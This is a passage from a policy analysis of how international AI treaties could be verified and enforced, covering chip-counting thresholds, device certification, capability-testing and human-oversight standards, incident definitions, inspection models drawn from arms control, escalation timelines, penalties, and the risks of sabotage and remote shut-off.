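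American regulators now use two limits, for this reason or a similar one. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip may qualify for sale to China if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*. That is only about 1% below the limit, and chips rarely reach their theoretical peak in practice, so a treaty would have to specify whether inspectors should use the manufacturer's peak figure or measure the speed themselves.

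### Forms and devices

A declaration form has to settle small questions of counting, because states that answer them differently could appear to be cheating. Epoch AI counts chips once customers have received them, even if they are not yet running, and does not subtract retired chips. If one state used this method and another counted only chips in use, their honest totals could differ by thousands even if they had the same chips.

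The American export licence form offers a starting point for an international standard. The regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile require exporters of AI chips to add up the total processing performance (TPP) of every chip in a shipment and enter the sum on the form. But the form covers only a sale, so it doesn't show which chips a state owns or what they compute.

The IAEA's questionnaire on the design of nuclear facilities is a fuller model. A state describes the site's layout, the flow of nuclear material and its accounting procedures. It sends the first information as soon as it decides to build, and an update whenever it plans a relevant change. An AI version could cover chip models, network links and power supply. For each computing job, it would also have to list the software versions and batch sizes that inspectors need to repeat the work exactly. States have not agreed on such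 a form.

The devices that check declarations need a different kind of standard, because both sides have to believe that nobody can tamper with them. Two established schemes come close, and neither excludes military buyers. Under the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), a laboratory tests a product against a published list of threats. More than 30 countries recognise one another's certificates, though generally only for the less demanding levels of testing. The American standard FIPS 140-3 covers devices that hold secret keys. At the highest of its four levels, a device must detect a break-in from any direction and erase its keys.

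Laboratories already test the chips in bank cards against attackers who physically hold the card. That threat is closer to the one a treaty verifier faces than the threats AI chip makers protect against, which exclude physical attacks. But no laboratory can guarantee that a device will withstand a state with years to work on it. A certificate for one sample also doesn't show that the device in the data centre is identical to that sample.

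The bigger gap is mutual acceptance of certifications. China and Russia are outside the Common Criteria arrangement, and China has its own certification for cryptographic products. The January 2026 American export rule has the same problem. It sensibly requires an independent laboratory to confirm each shipment's performance from a sample the laboratory chooses, but the laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and test there. For a treaty, each side could certify a verification device in its own laboratory, and they would install it only if both approved. The two laboratories would first need to agree on a list of attacks to try. Baker and colleagues also point out that many of these devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

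### Capability tests without a pass mark

Standards for testing models help testers choose a method but do not determine whether a model complies with a limit. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*, which was in the final stage before publication in August 2025, describes testing techniques and relates them to the stages of an AI system's life. It takes those stages from ISO/IEC 22989, the basic vocabulary for AI. A shared vocabulary helps inspectors who speak different languages, but it does not specify how many times a model may attempt a task or which score breaks a limit.

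Two inspectors could both follow good practice and still disagree about what a model can do, because one might give it ten attempts without tools while the other fine-tunes it first and gives it 100 attempts. A treaty protocol would therefore also have to specify the computing budget and the amount of fine-tuning. The government AI institutes have come closest to this with their joint exercises, but they did not set a limit for any capability.

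ISO/IEC is also working on how to judge compliance with AI standards in general. Its AI committee, JTC 1/SC 42, backed a joint group to write guidance for certification schemes (*Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). This guidance could help a treaty body set up its own scheme, though the body would still have to choose the tests.

### Human control in other people's words

Standards writers have not distinguished human oversight from human control. The draft of ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), covers "human control and monitoring of AI systems" and calls both human oversight. An officer who watches a screen while a drone picks its targets might satisfy the monitoring part without controlling the drone. ISO/IEC 22989 is even less suited to a weapons treaty because it treats a system as controllable if a human "or another external agent"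 can intervene, and that agent could be a second computer.

The draft builds on an earlier document, ISO/IEC (2024), which is more promising. It covers handing control from a machine to a person, including what the handover requires and how to respond to uncertainty during it. Engineers could turn these ideas into measurements, such as the number of seconds an operator needs to take over a drone. None of these documents formally excludes military use, but they were written for all kinds of organisations, and as guidance they leave a great deal to the reader's judgement.

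European standards writers are producing a stricter standard, with requirements as well as guidance. BSI, Britain's standards body, published a draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, in July 2026. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, in any sector. Its legal force would come from the EU AI Act, which does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

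NATO has tried to write a military standard. In February 2023, its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard that would turn the alliance's principles into concrete checks. NATO (2023) expected to finish it by the end of that year, but the timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, lists the start of the work but not its completion. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO was still planning to recommend best practices for testing and certification. The alliance also has its own version of a Pentagon toolkit for responsible AI, but Breaking Defense reported that it was not public, so outside inspectors could not use it.

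The principles are too loose to settle a dispute. NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". If an operator watched a truck on screen for 40 seconds before firing, one inspector might find that appropriate and another might not. They would reach the same answer under a rule that required at least 30 seconds of live video and a working abort button. But an operator who spent the 30 seconds looking at a phone would also pass, so inspectors would need other evidence too, such as operators' refusals to fire on false targets in exercises.

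IEEE, the international engineers' association, has a research group on autonomy in defence. The group's 2024 framework describes the decisions people make over the life of a weapon system, from design to retirement. It could help negotiators decide whose decisions to record, but it is not a certifiable standard. None of this work supplies a common format for the sealed attack records that Gubrud and Altmann propose. Without one, investigators from two countries might not even be able to compare the clocks on a drone and its control station.

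### Which incidents to report

The US-China incident channel has no public definition of an incident. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This definition is fairly easy to apply, but the Act excludes military systems. Harm is also the wrong threshold for many military incidents. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 hurt nobody, so a rule based on harm would not have required anyone to report it.

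The IAEA's list of anomalies suggests a better approach. It includes a missing significant quantity of nuclear material, but also events that inspectors can observe without knowing why they happened, such as a broken seal, signs of tampering or a refusal to admit them. A list for an AI channel could likewise include an uncrewed vehicle that crosses a border without an order, or one that stays out of contact for more than ten minutes near foreign forces. Two duty officers would then probably make the same decision. False alarms in nuclear warning systems meet the same test, but governments would be reluctant to reveal them to a rival.

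### Who gets to write them

Companies hold much of the knowledge needed to write these standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security developed TPP with a technical advisory committee, and its limits have tended to track companies' products. In 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, set a limit for computer software and technology of 0.04 on its new performance scale. The bureau's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that this limit relied on chip makers' forecasts, and that one planned Intel processor scored 0.0384. The 2026 TPP limit of 21,000 likewise falls just above the score of AMD's MI325X. Setting limits this way may be reasonable for trade, where regulators don't want to restrict widely available products, but a treaty limit should depend on what the chips could be used to do.

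Companies also design products around published thresholds. IFP describes Nvidia's H20 as a downgraded chip made to stay within the American ones. In 2023 the regulators added a measure of performance per square millimetre of chip, because a company could otherwise have wired many small chips together to match a restricted one. Governments as well as companies would look for ways around a treaty's counting rule.

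China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement or NATO, so ISO/IEC is a more natural place for a shared standard. American and Chinese experts both sit on its AI committee, where each participating country has one vote. A draft can pass even if either country objects, which is acceptable for a voluntary standard but not for a rule used to decide whether one of them has broken a treaty. The two governments would probably write the counting rule themselves and borrow from ISO/IEC where they could.

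Smaller states would struggle to influence either process. Germany's standards body sells the human-oversight draft for €74.40, but the years of expert time needed to shape such a text cost far more. A treaty body could pay for engineers from states without advanced AI to take part. It could also have them run the two-inspector test, which would show whether people who had not written the standard could apply it.

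### Changing a standard in time

Standards develop slowly compared with AI. DIN, the German standards body, records that work on the human-oversight guidance began in August 2023. A committee draft went to a ballot in December 2024, and the public could comment on the next draft until February 2026, so two and a half years of work had not produced a final text. ISO/IEC's AI committee moved another project, on the robustness of neural networks, to a 36-month schedule.

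Export controls have moved faster when one government could act alone. Within about a year, the United States replaced the unit it had adopted in 2022. The Wassenaar states took longer to replace their old measure of computer speed. Experts had suggested alternatives since 1999, but the United States did not propose a new limit until April 2005. The other states agreed that December, and the American rule took effect in April 2006. By then the old formula overstated how fast ordinary computers were at scientific work by up to a factor of two, because it counted calculations with short numbers.

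The 2006 replacement counted only calculations with 64-bit numbers. This made sense for the scientific supercomputers of the time, but AI chips now rely on shorter numbers, which the new measure no longer counted. Nvidia's B300 would score far below the older H100 on this measure. A treaty that put a unit like this in its main text could restrict the wrong chips.

States can reduce this risk by declaring how many chips of each model they have instead of a single total. If the unit changed, the verifier could recalculate every state's total without asking for new declarations. The treaty should also state each threshold in only one place. In 2006 American regulators found an old computer limit in a section on licence processing that officials had repeatedly overlooked while raising limits elsewhere.

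The counting rule could go in a technical annex. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members make technical changes to its annexes without a full amendment if no member objects to a recommendation from its executive council within 90 days. But a state that benefits from an outdated unit has a strong reason to object. To prevent a deadlock, the treaty could lower its threshold automatically unless the members agreed on another figure.

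An automatic reduction would make the verifier's job harder, though. If a limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents halved every year, it would fall to 1,250 after three years. From outside, a site of that size looks much like a hospital or a supermarket.

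## Who inspects, and what follows a finding

Even with a shared standard for judging evidence, states need someone to collect the evidence and act on it. They could give this work to each other, to an international inspectorate, to a network of their AI safety institutes, or to private assessors with a public licence. The first two rows of the table follow arms control practice, but the last two are guesses because nobody has used either arrangement to police a treaty between rivals.

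| | Access | Staff | Who sees the data | Who decides | How a member can block action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two rivals** | Equal quotas of visits | Each side's officials, escorted by the host | Both governments | Each government for itself | Refuse visits or stop attending talks |
| **International inspectorate** | Routine visits, and special ones on request | International civil servants | The inspectorate, with summaries for members | An elected council | Win enough council votes, or use a veto at the UN Security Council |
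| **National institutes** | Whatever the host allows | Government scientists | The host and partners it admits | Nobody, unless a treaty names a body | Withhold the model or site |
| **Licensed assessors** | Set by the licence | Private employees | The assessor, the developer and the regulator | The regulator | Revoke the licence, or license only friendly firms |

### Two rivals: New START

New START allowed 18 visits a year, up to ten to missile, submarine and bomber bases and up to eight to places such as storage depots and test ranges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. The rules for inspections were detailed. The State Department's *Inspection Protocol* for the older START treaty required each side to submit its inspectors' names, birth dates and passport numbers, and allowed the other side to object to individuals. New START's negotiators agreed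 that inspectors could bring "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Under START, the American and Russian team chiefs both signed a factual report of each visit, as slides published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee show.

Disputes went to a joint commission, which Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, calls "all-important". It decided by consensus and could not impose a decision on either side. If one side argued that a new weapon should count under the treaty, the other did not have to agree.

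New START inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) says that Russia had also failed to convene the commission since 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty and stopped sending data, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States then withheld its own data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Washington had not answered a Russian offer to respect the limits informally (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

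Without inspectors, the United States could still roughly judge Russian compliance using national technical means. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that American officials saw no large-scale breach, but thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. This fallback would be much weaker for an AI agreement. If China closed a data centre to inspectors, the United States could still estimate its size by satellite, but would immediately lose most of the evidence about its use.

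Satellites used for verification also need some protection from interference. New START forbade each side to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, for example by jamming satellites. The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) records experts' concern that this ban would expire with the treaty. States could put such a ban in a separate agreement so that it would survive if an AI treaty collapsed.

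### An inspectorate, and a treaty without one

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states and its own inspectors, who make routine visits. Any member can also request a "challenge inspection" of another, which the accused state cannot refuse. Inspectors can go in at 12 hours' notice, according to a study of past security agreements by Wasil and colleagues. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

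The accused state therefore needs 31 votes to stop an inspection. If the council instead had to approve each inspection by its usual two-thirds majority, 14 members could block one. An AI treaty should likewise let inspections proceed unless the council votes to stop them. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, perhaps because a request is a public accusation and may provoke one in return. The power may have deterred some cheating, but an AI treaty should not depend on governments' willingness to use it. Inspectors could choose some sites at random, so that a visit would not imply suspicion.

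The OPCW has been weaker at dealing with violations. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended Syria's rights and privileges in 2021, while Russia protected Syria with vetoes at the UN Security Council. Later the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. The OPCW called the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and had not opened an official inspection when Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024, though Russia had lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in an election. The United States and China, the two states that matter most for AI, also have Security Council vetoes.

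Powerful states would probably want permanent seats on any AI council. The IAEA's board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology, and the OPCW reserves some for countries with large chemical industries. Such seats give powerful states a reason to join, but also let a state vote on its own case. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this for challenge inspections by barring both the accuser and the accused from the vote.

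The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and the United States had no right to send anyone to check. It could have complained to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

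Western governments learned the programme's scale from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. Their case should worry anyone who relies on whistleblowers to find hidden data centres. Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people. If each had independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, about five would have done so every year. Instead, the first of these defectors came forward after 16 years, presumably because the same secrecy and fear affected everyone.

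Inspectors might have missed Biopreparat, as they missed Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. The United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001, arguing that a cheat could still hide work at undeclared sites. It also worried about commercial secrets. Baker is more hopeful, noting that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. An AI inspectorate could begin with a few declared sites, as long as the treaty already gave it the authority to expand.

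### Institutes and private assessors

National AI institutes already have expert staff and have run joint tests. They could start exchanging technical questions soon, without a treaty. But none has a right to enter another country's data centre, and each belongs to a government that might not want it to report a violation at home.

Private assessors can get deeper access, as METR did at Anthropic, but the developer can end that access. A public licence could remedy this by requiring developers to admit an assessor the regulator chooses. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that independent auditors could check limits on the development and deployment of leading models. In September, however, American AI executives signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight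 of AI risks* (2026).

Governments already let private "classification societies" inspect ships on their behalf, and shipowners pay for the inspections. After the tanker *Prestige* broke up off Spain in 2002, Spain sued the American society that had certified it, and lost after almost ten years. Liability may therefore be a poor substitute for a regulator that can revoke an inspector's licence. Liability would help even less between rival states, since the United States would be unlikely to trust an inspector licensed and paid in China.

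A US-China agreement would probably start with the two governments checking each other, because neither is likely to let other countries vote on its conduct. They could still put inspectors from other countries on their teams.

### From alarm to decision

Baker and colleagues list increasingly burdensome ways to follow up an unclear finding: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a pause in computing, and a partial penalty. A treaty would need deadlines for these steps. The deadlines below are hypothetical.

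| Step | What happens | Time allowed | Days since the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical query | The operator explains what the chips were doing | 1 day | 1 |
| Extra data | A trusted cluster re-runs a random sample of the records | 3 days | 4 |
| Visit | Inspectors count chips, check seals and fit faster power probes | 3 days | 7 |
| Joint finding | Both sides sign the agreed facts and list what they dispute | 3 days | 10 |
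| Decision | The council, or the two governments, choose a response | 4 days | 14 |

Suppose a treaty allows only inference at a site with 10,000 chips. One night the power meter records a steady two-second cycle, which could come from training or from a large batch of stored requests. The operator replies that 2,000 chips were working through a backlog of documents. The verifier picks 21 segments of the declared work to re-run. Twenty match, but the record of the twenty-first is missing, and the operator blames a failed disk.

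An operator with a gap in its records may still be honest, even if honest operators rarely lose any. Suppose they lose one record in 1,000, so that a sample of 21 has a 2% chance of containing at least one gap. If only one alarm in 100 comes from a real violation, and a cheat would always have a gap, then only about a third of the operators with a gap would be cheating. The visit might not show whether an operator cheated either, because the inspectors could find every chip and seal in place and still not know what had happened a week earlier.

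Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for doubtful violations, so that a state cannot build up a large violation from many doubtful ones. The council might double the number of records it samples at the site for six months and bill the state. An operator who refuses to cooperate at any step should face a harsher response. Nuclear inspectors already presume that a refusal points to a violation, since otherwise a cheat could avoid a finding by not answering.

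The finding also has to establish whether the government was involved or a company acted alone. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations they could reasonably have detected. A government would then look complicit in a company's violation unless it had reported the company first.

Two weeks from alarm to decision is fast by diplomatic standards. A host can keep chemical weapons inspectors out of a challenged site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, so with 12 hours' notice, gaining access alone can take five days. If the alarm came on the first day of a forbidden 60-day training run, the run would be about a quarter finished by the time of the decision, and there would still be time to stop it. But the 14-hour fine-tuning job from the earlier example would end before the operator had to answer the first question, and copying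 a one-terabyte model over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes.

These faster violations require a response before anyone knows whether the alarm is real. Baker and colleagues would let the verifier demand a pause in extreme cases. At $2 per chip-hour, a price they use for an H100, stopping all 10,000 chips for two weeks would cost about $6.7 million. No operator would accept that for every false alarm. A cheaper precaution would be to have a gateway at the edge of the site automatically block large outgoing transfers while the chips kept working. This would keep a new model in the building, though people inside could still use it. It would not help if a copy had left before the alarm.

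### Penalties that states control

Publicly accusing a state of a violation is the easiest response to a finding, but the accused government can often ignore it. In January 2023 the State Department formally accused Russia of violating New START. A month later Russia suspended its participation in the treaty.

A state can also suspend its own duties, as the United States did when it withheld data from Russia. For AI this could backfire, because if China barred inspectors and the United States did the same, each would know less about the other, and a state hiding a violation would benefit. Keeping the inspections and relaxing the limit would be better. If one state exceeded a compute cap by 20%, the treaty could let the other exceed it by the same amount. That would remove much of the violator's advantage, but it would risk restarting the race that the cap was meant to prevent.

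Cutting off chip supplies works slowly. If a fifth of a state's chips wear out each year, it will still have 80% of them after one year and 64% after two, more than enough for a 60-day run. The threat also does little to deter a state that makes its own chips or already faces export controls.

Sanctions can do more damage, but they work only if the target expects them to end once it complies. A state that expects punishment either way loses little more by cheating, so the threat of sanctions does little to deter it. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and UN sanctions followed. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then began to exceed the limits.

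The 2015 deal also prevented any Security Council member from vetoing the return of UN sanctions on Iran. If a party complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, though Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. The United States and China agreed in advance to this rule for Iran, but they would be much less likely to accept it for themselves.

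### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a response that needs no council. They argue that if one state tried to gain lasting dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals could start by covertly spoiling a training run, then launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and expect fear of it to discourage states from trying. Sabotage has the advantage of speed, and large data centres are hard to protect.

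Knowing when to attack would be difficult, however, because a model close to a dangerous capability looks much like any other model, whereas a missile launch is visible. In the example above, even after the operator had cooperated for a week, there was still a one-in-three chance that it was cheating. A government that acted on evidence like that would usually attack an innocent site, as the United States may have done when it bombed the pharmaceutical plant in Sudan.

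Sabotage may also achieve little. Developers regularly save the state of a training run, so an attack that stops the run might set them back only a few hours if a copy exists elsewhere. Destroying the chips would cause a longer delay, but a nuclear-armed state might treat the bombing of its data centre as the start of a war.

The threat of sabotage also conflicts with verification, because a complete declaration of data centres is a list of targets. A state that expected sabotage would have good reason to hide some sites or put them underground. Supporters can reply that rivals will plan such attacks whether or not a treaty exists. If so, inspections that reassure both sides are more valuable, but negotiators would need to pair them with a promise not to attack declared sites.

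### Misuse of the inspection system

Inspectors and their equipment could also do harm. A sensor in a data centre might secretly copy models or carry a hidden function that damages the chips. Baker and colleagues would guard against this by publishing the designs and taking apart randomly chosen devices, much as proposed for the guarantee processor. They also suggest keeping the devices off the internet, so that the verifier could not send a sabotage command to thousands of them at once.

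Stored records also pose a risk. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting them after a short time, perhaps days, especially if no discrepancies turn up. But in the procedure above, the verifier may need the records four days after an alarm, so the deletion deadline would have to allow for that.

Remote shut-off is more dangerous. If chips needed a regular licence from the verifier to run, whoever issued the licences could threaten during a crisis, such as one over Taiwan, to shut down the computers in the other side's hospitals and banks along with its military ones. Baker and colleagues, like Petrie and colleagues, would require several parties to approve any such enforcement.

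It matters a great deal whether that approval is needed to switch chips off or to keep them running. Suppose seven states hold keys and five must agree before anyone can switch chips off. The United States and two allies could not do it alone, but any three states could block a shutdown of a country that had cheated. If five states instead had to approve each licence renewal, any three could shut down a country's data centres by doing nothing. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version, in which a state's own chips issue the licences and the verifier only watches. The verifier could not refuse a licence, but it would see every one issued, so hidden chips could not get one unnoticed.

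A single inspectorate that knew what every large data centre was running would hold information that no government has today. Its director, or the states that supplied most of its staff, might use that information to favour their own companies. Baker and colleagues propose reducing this risk by restricting verification to large-scale computing and releasing as little information as possible.

### The UN call and the Paris Call

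At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) lists safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements as the suggested starting points. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

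The UN has two new bodies to build on, though neither is an inspectorate. Its scientific panel gives governments shared evidence, and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets each government state its views. The panel warned in June that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", and the dialogue first met in July, according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a timeline by UNRIC, a UN information office.

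A year may be enough to agree on principles and incident reports, but it is very little time to agree on inspections. Ten years of work on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention ended in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft protocol. The framework could still settle who may request a visit and how many votes it takes to stop one. It could leave the equipment for later, since Harack and colleagues expect that to take about five years. But the leading states would be most reluctant to grant those powers over visits.

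Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They include France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", so a company could refuse every tester and still claim to have kept its promise. The call sets no deadlines or common risk limits.
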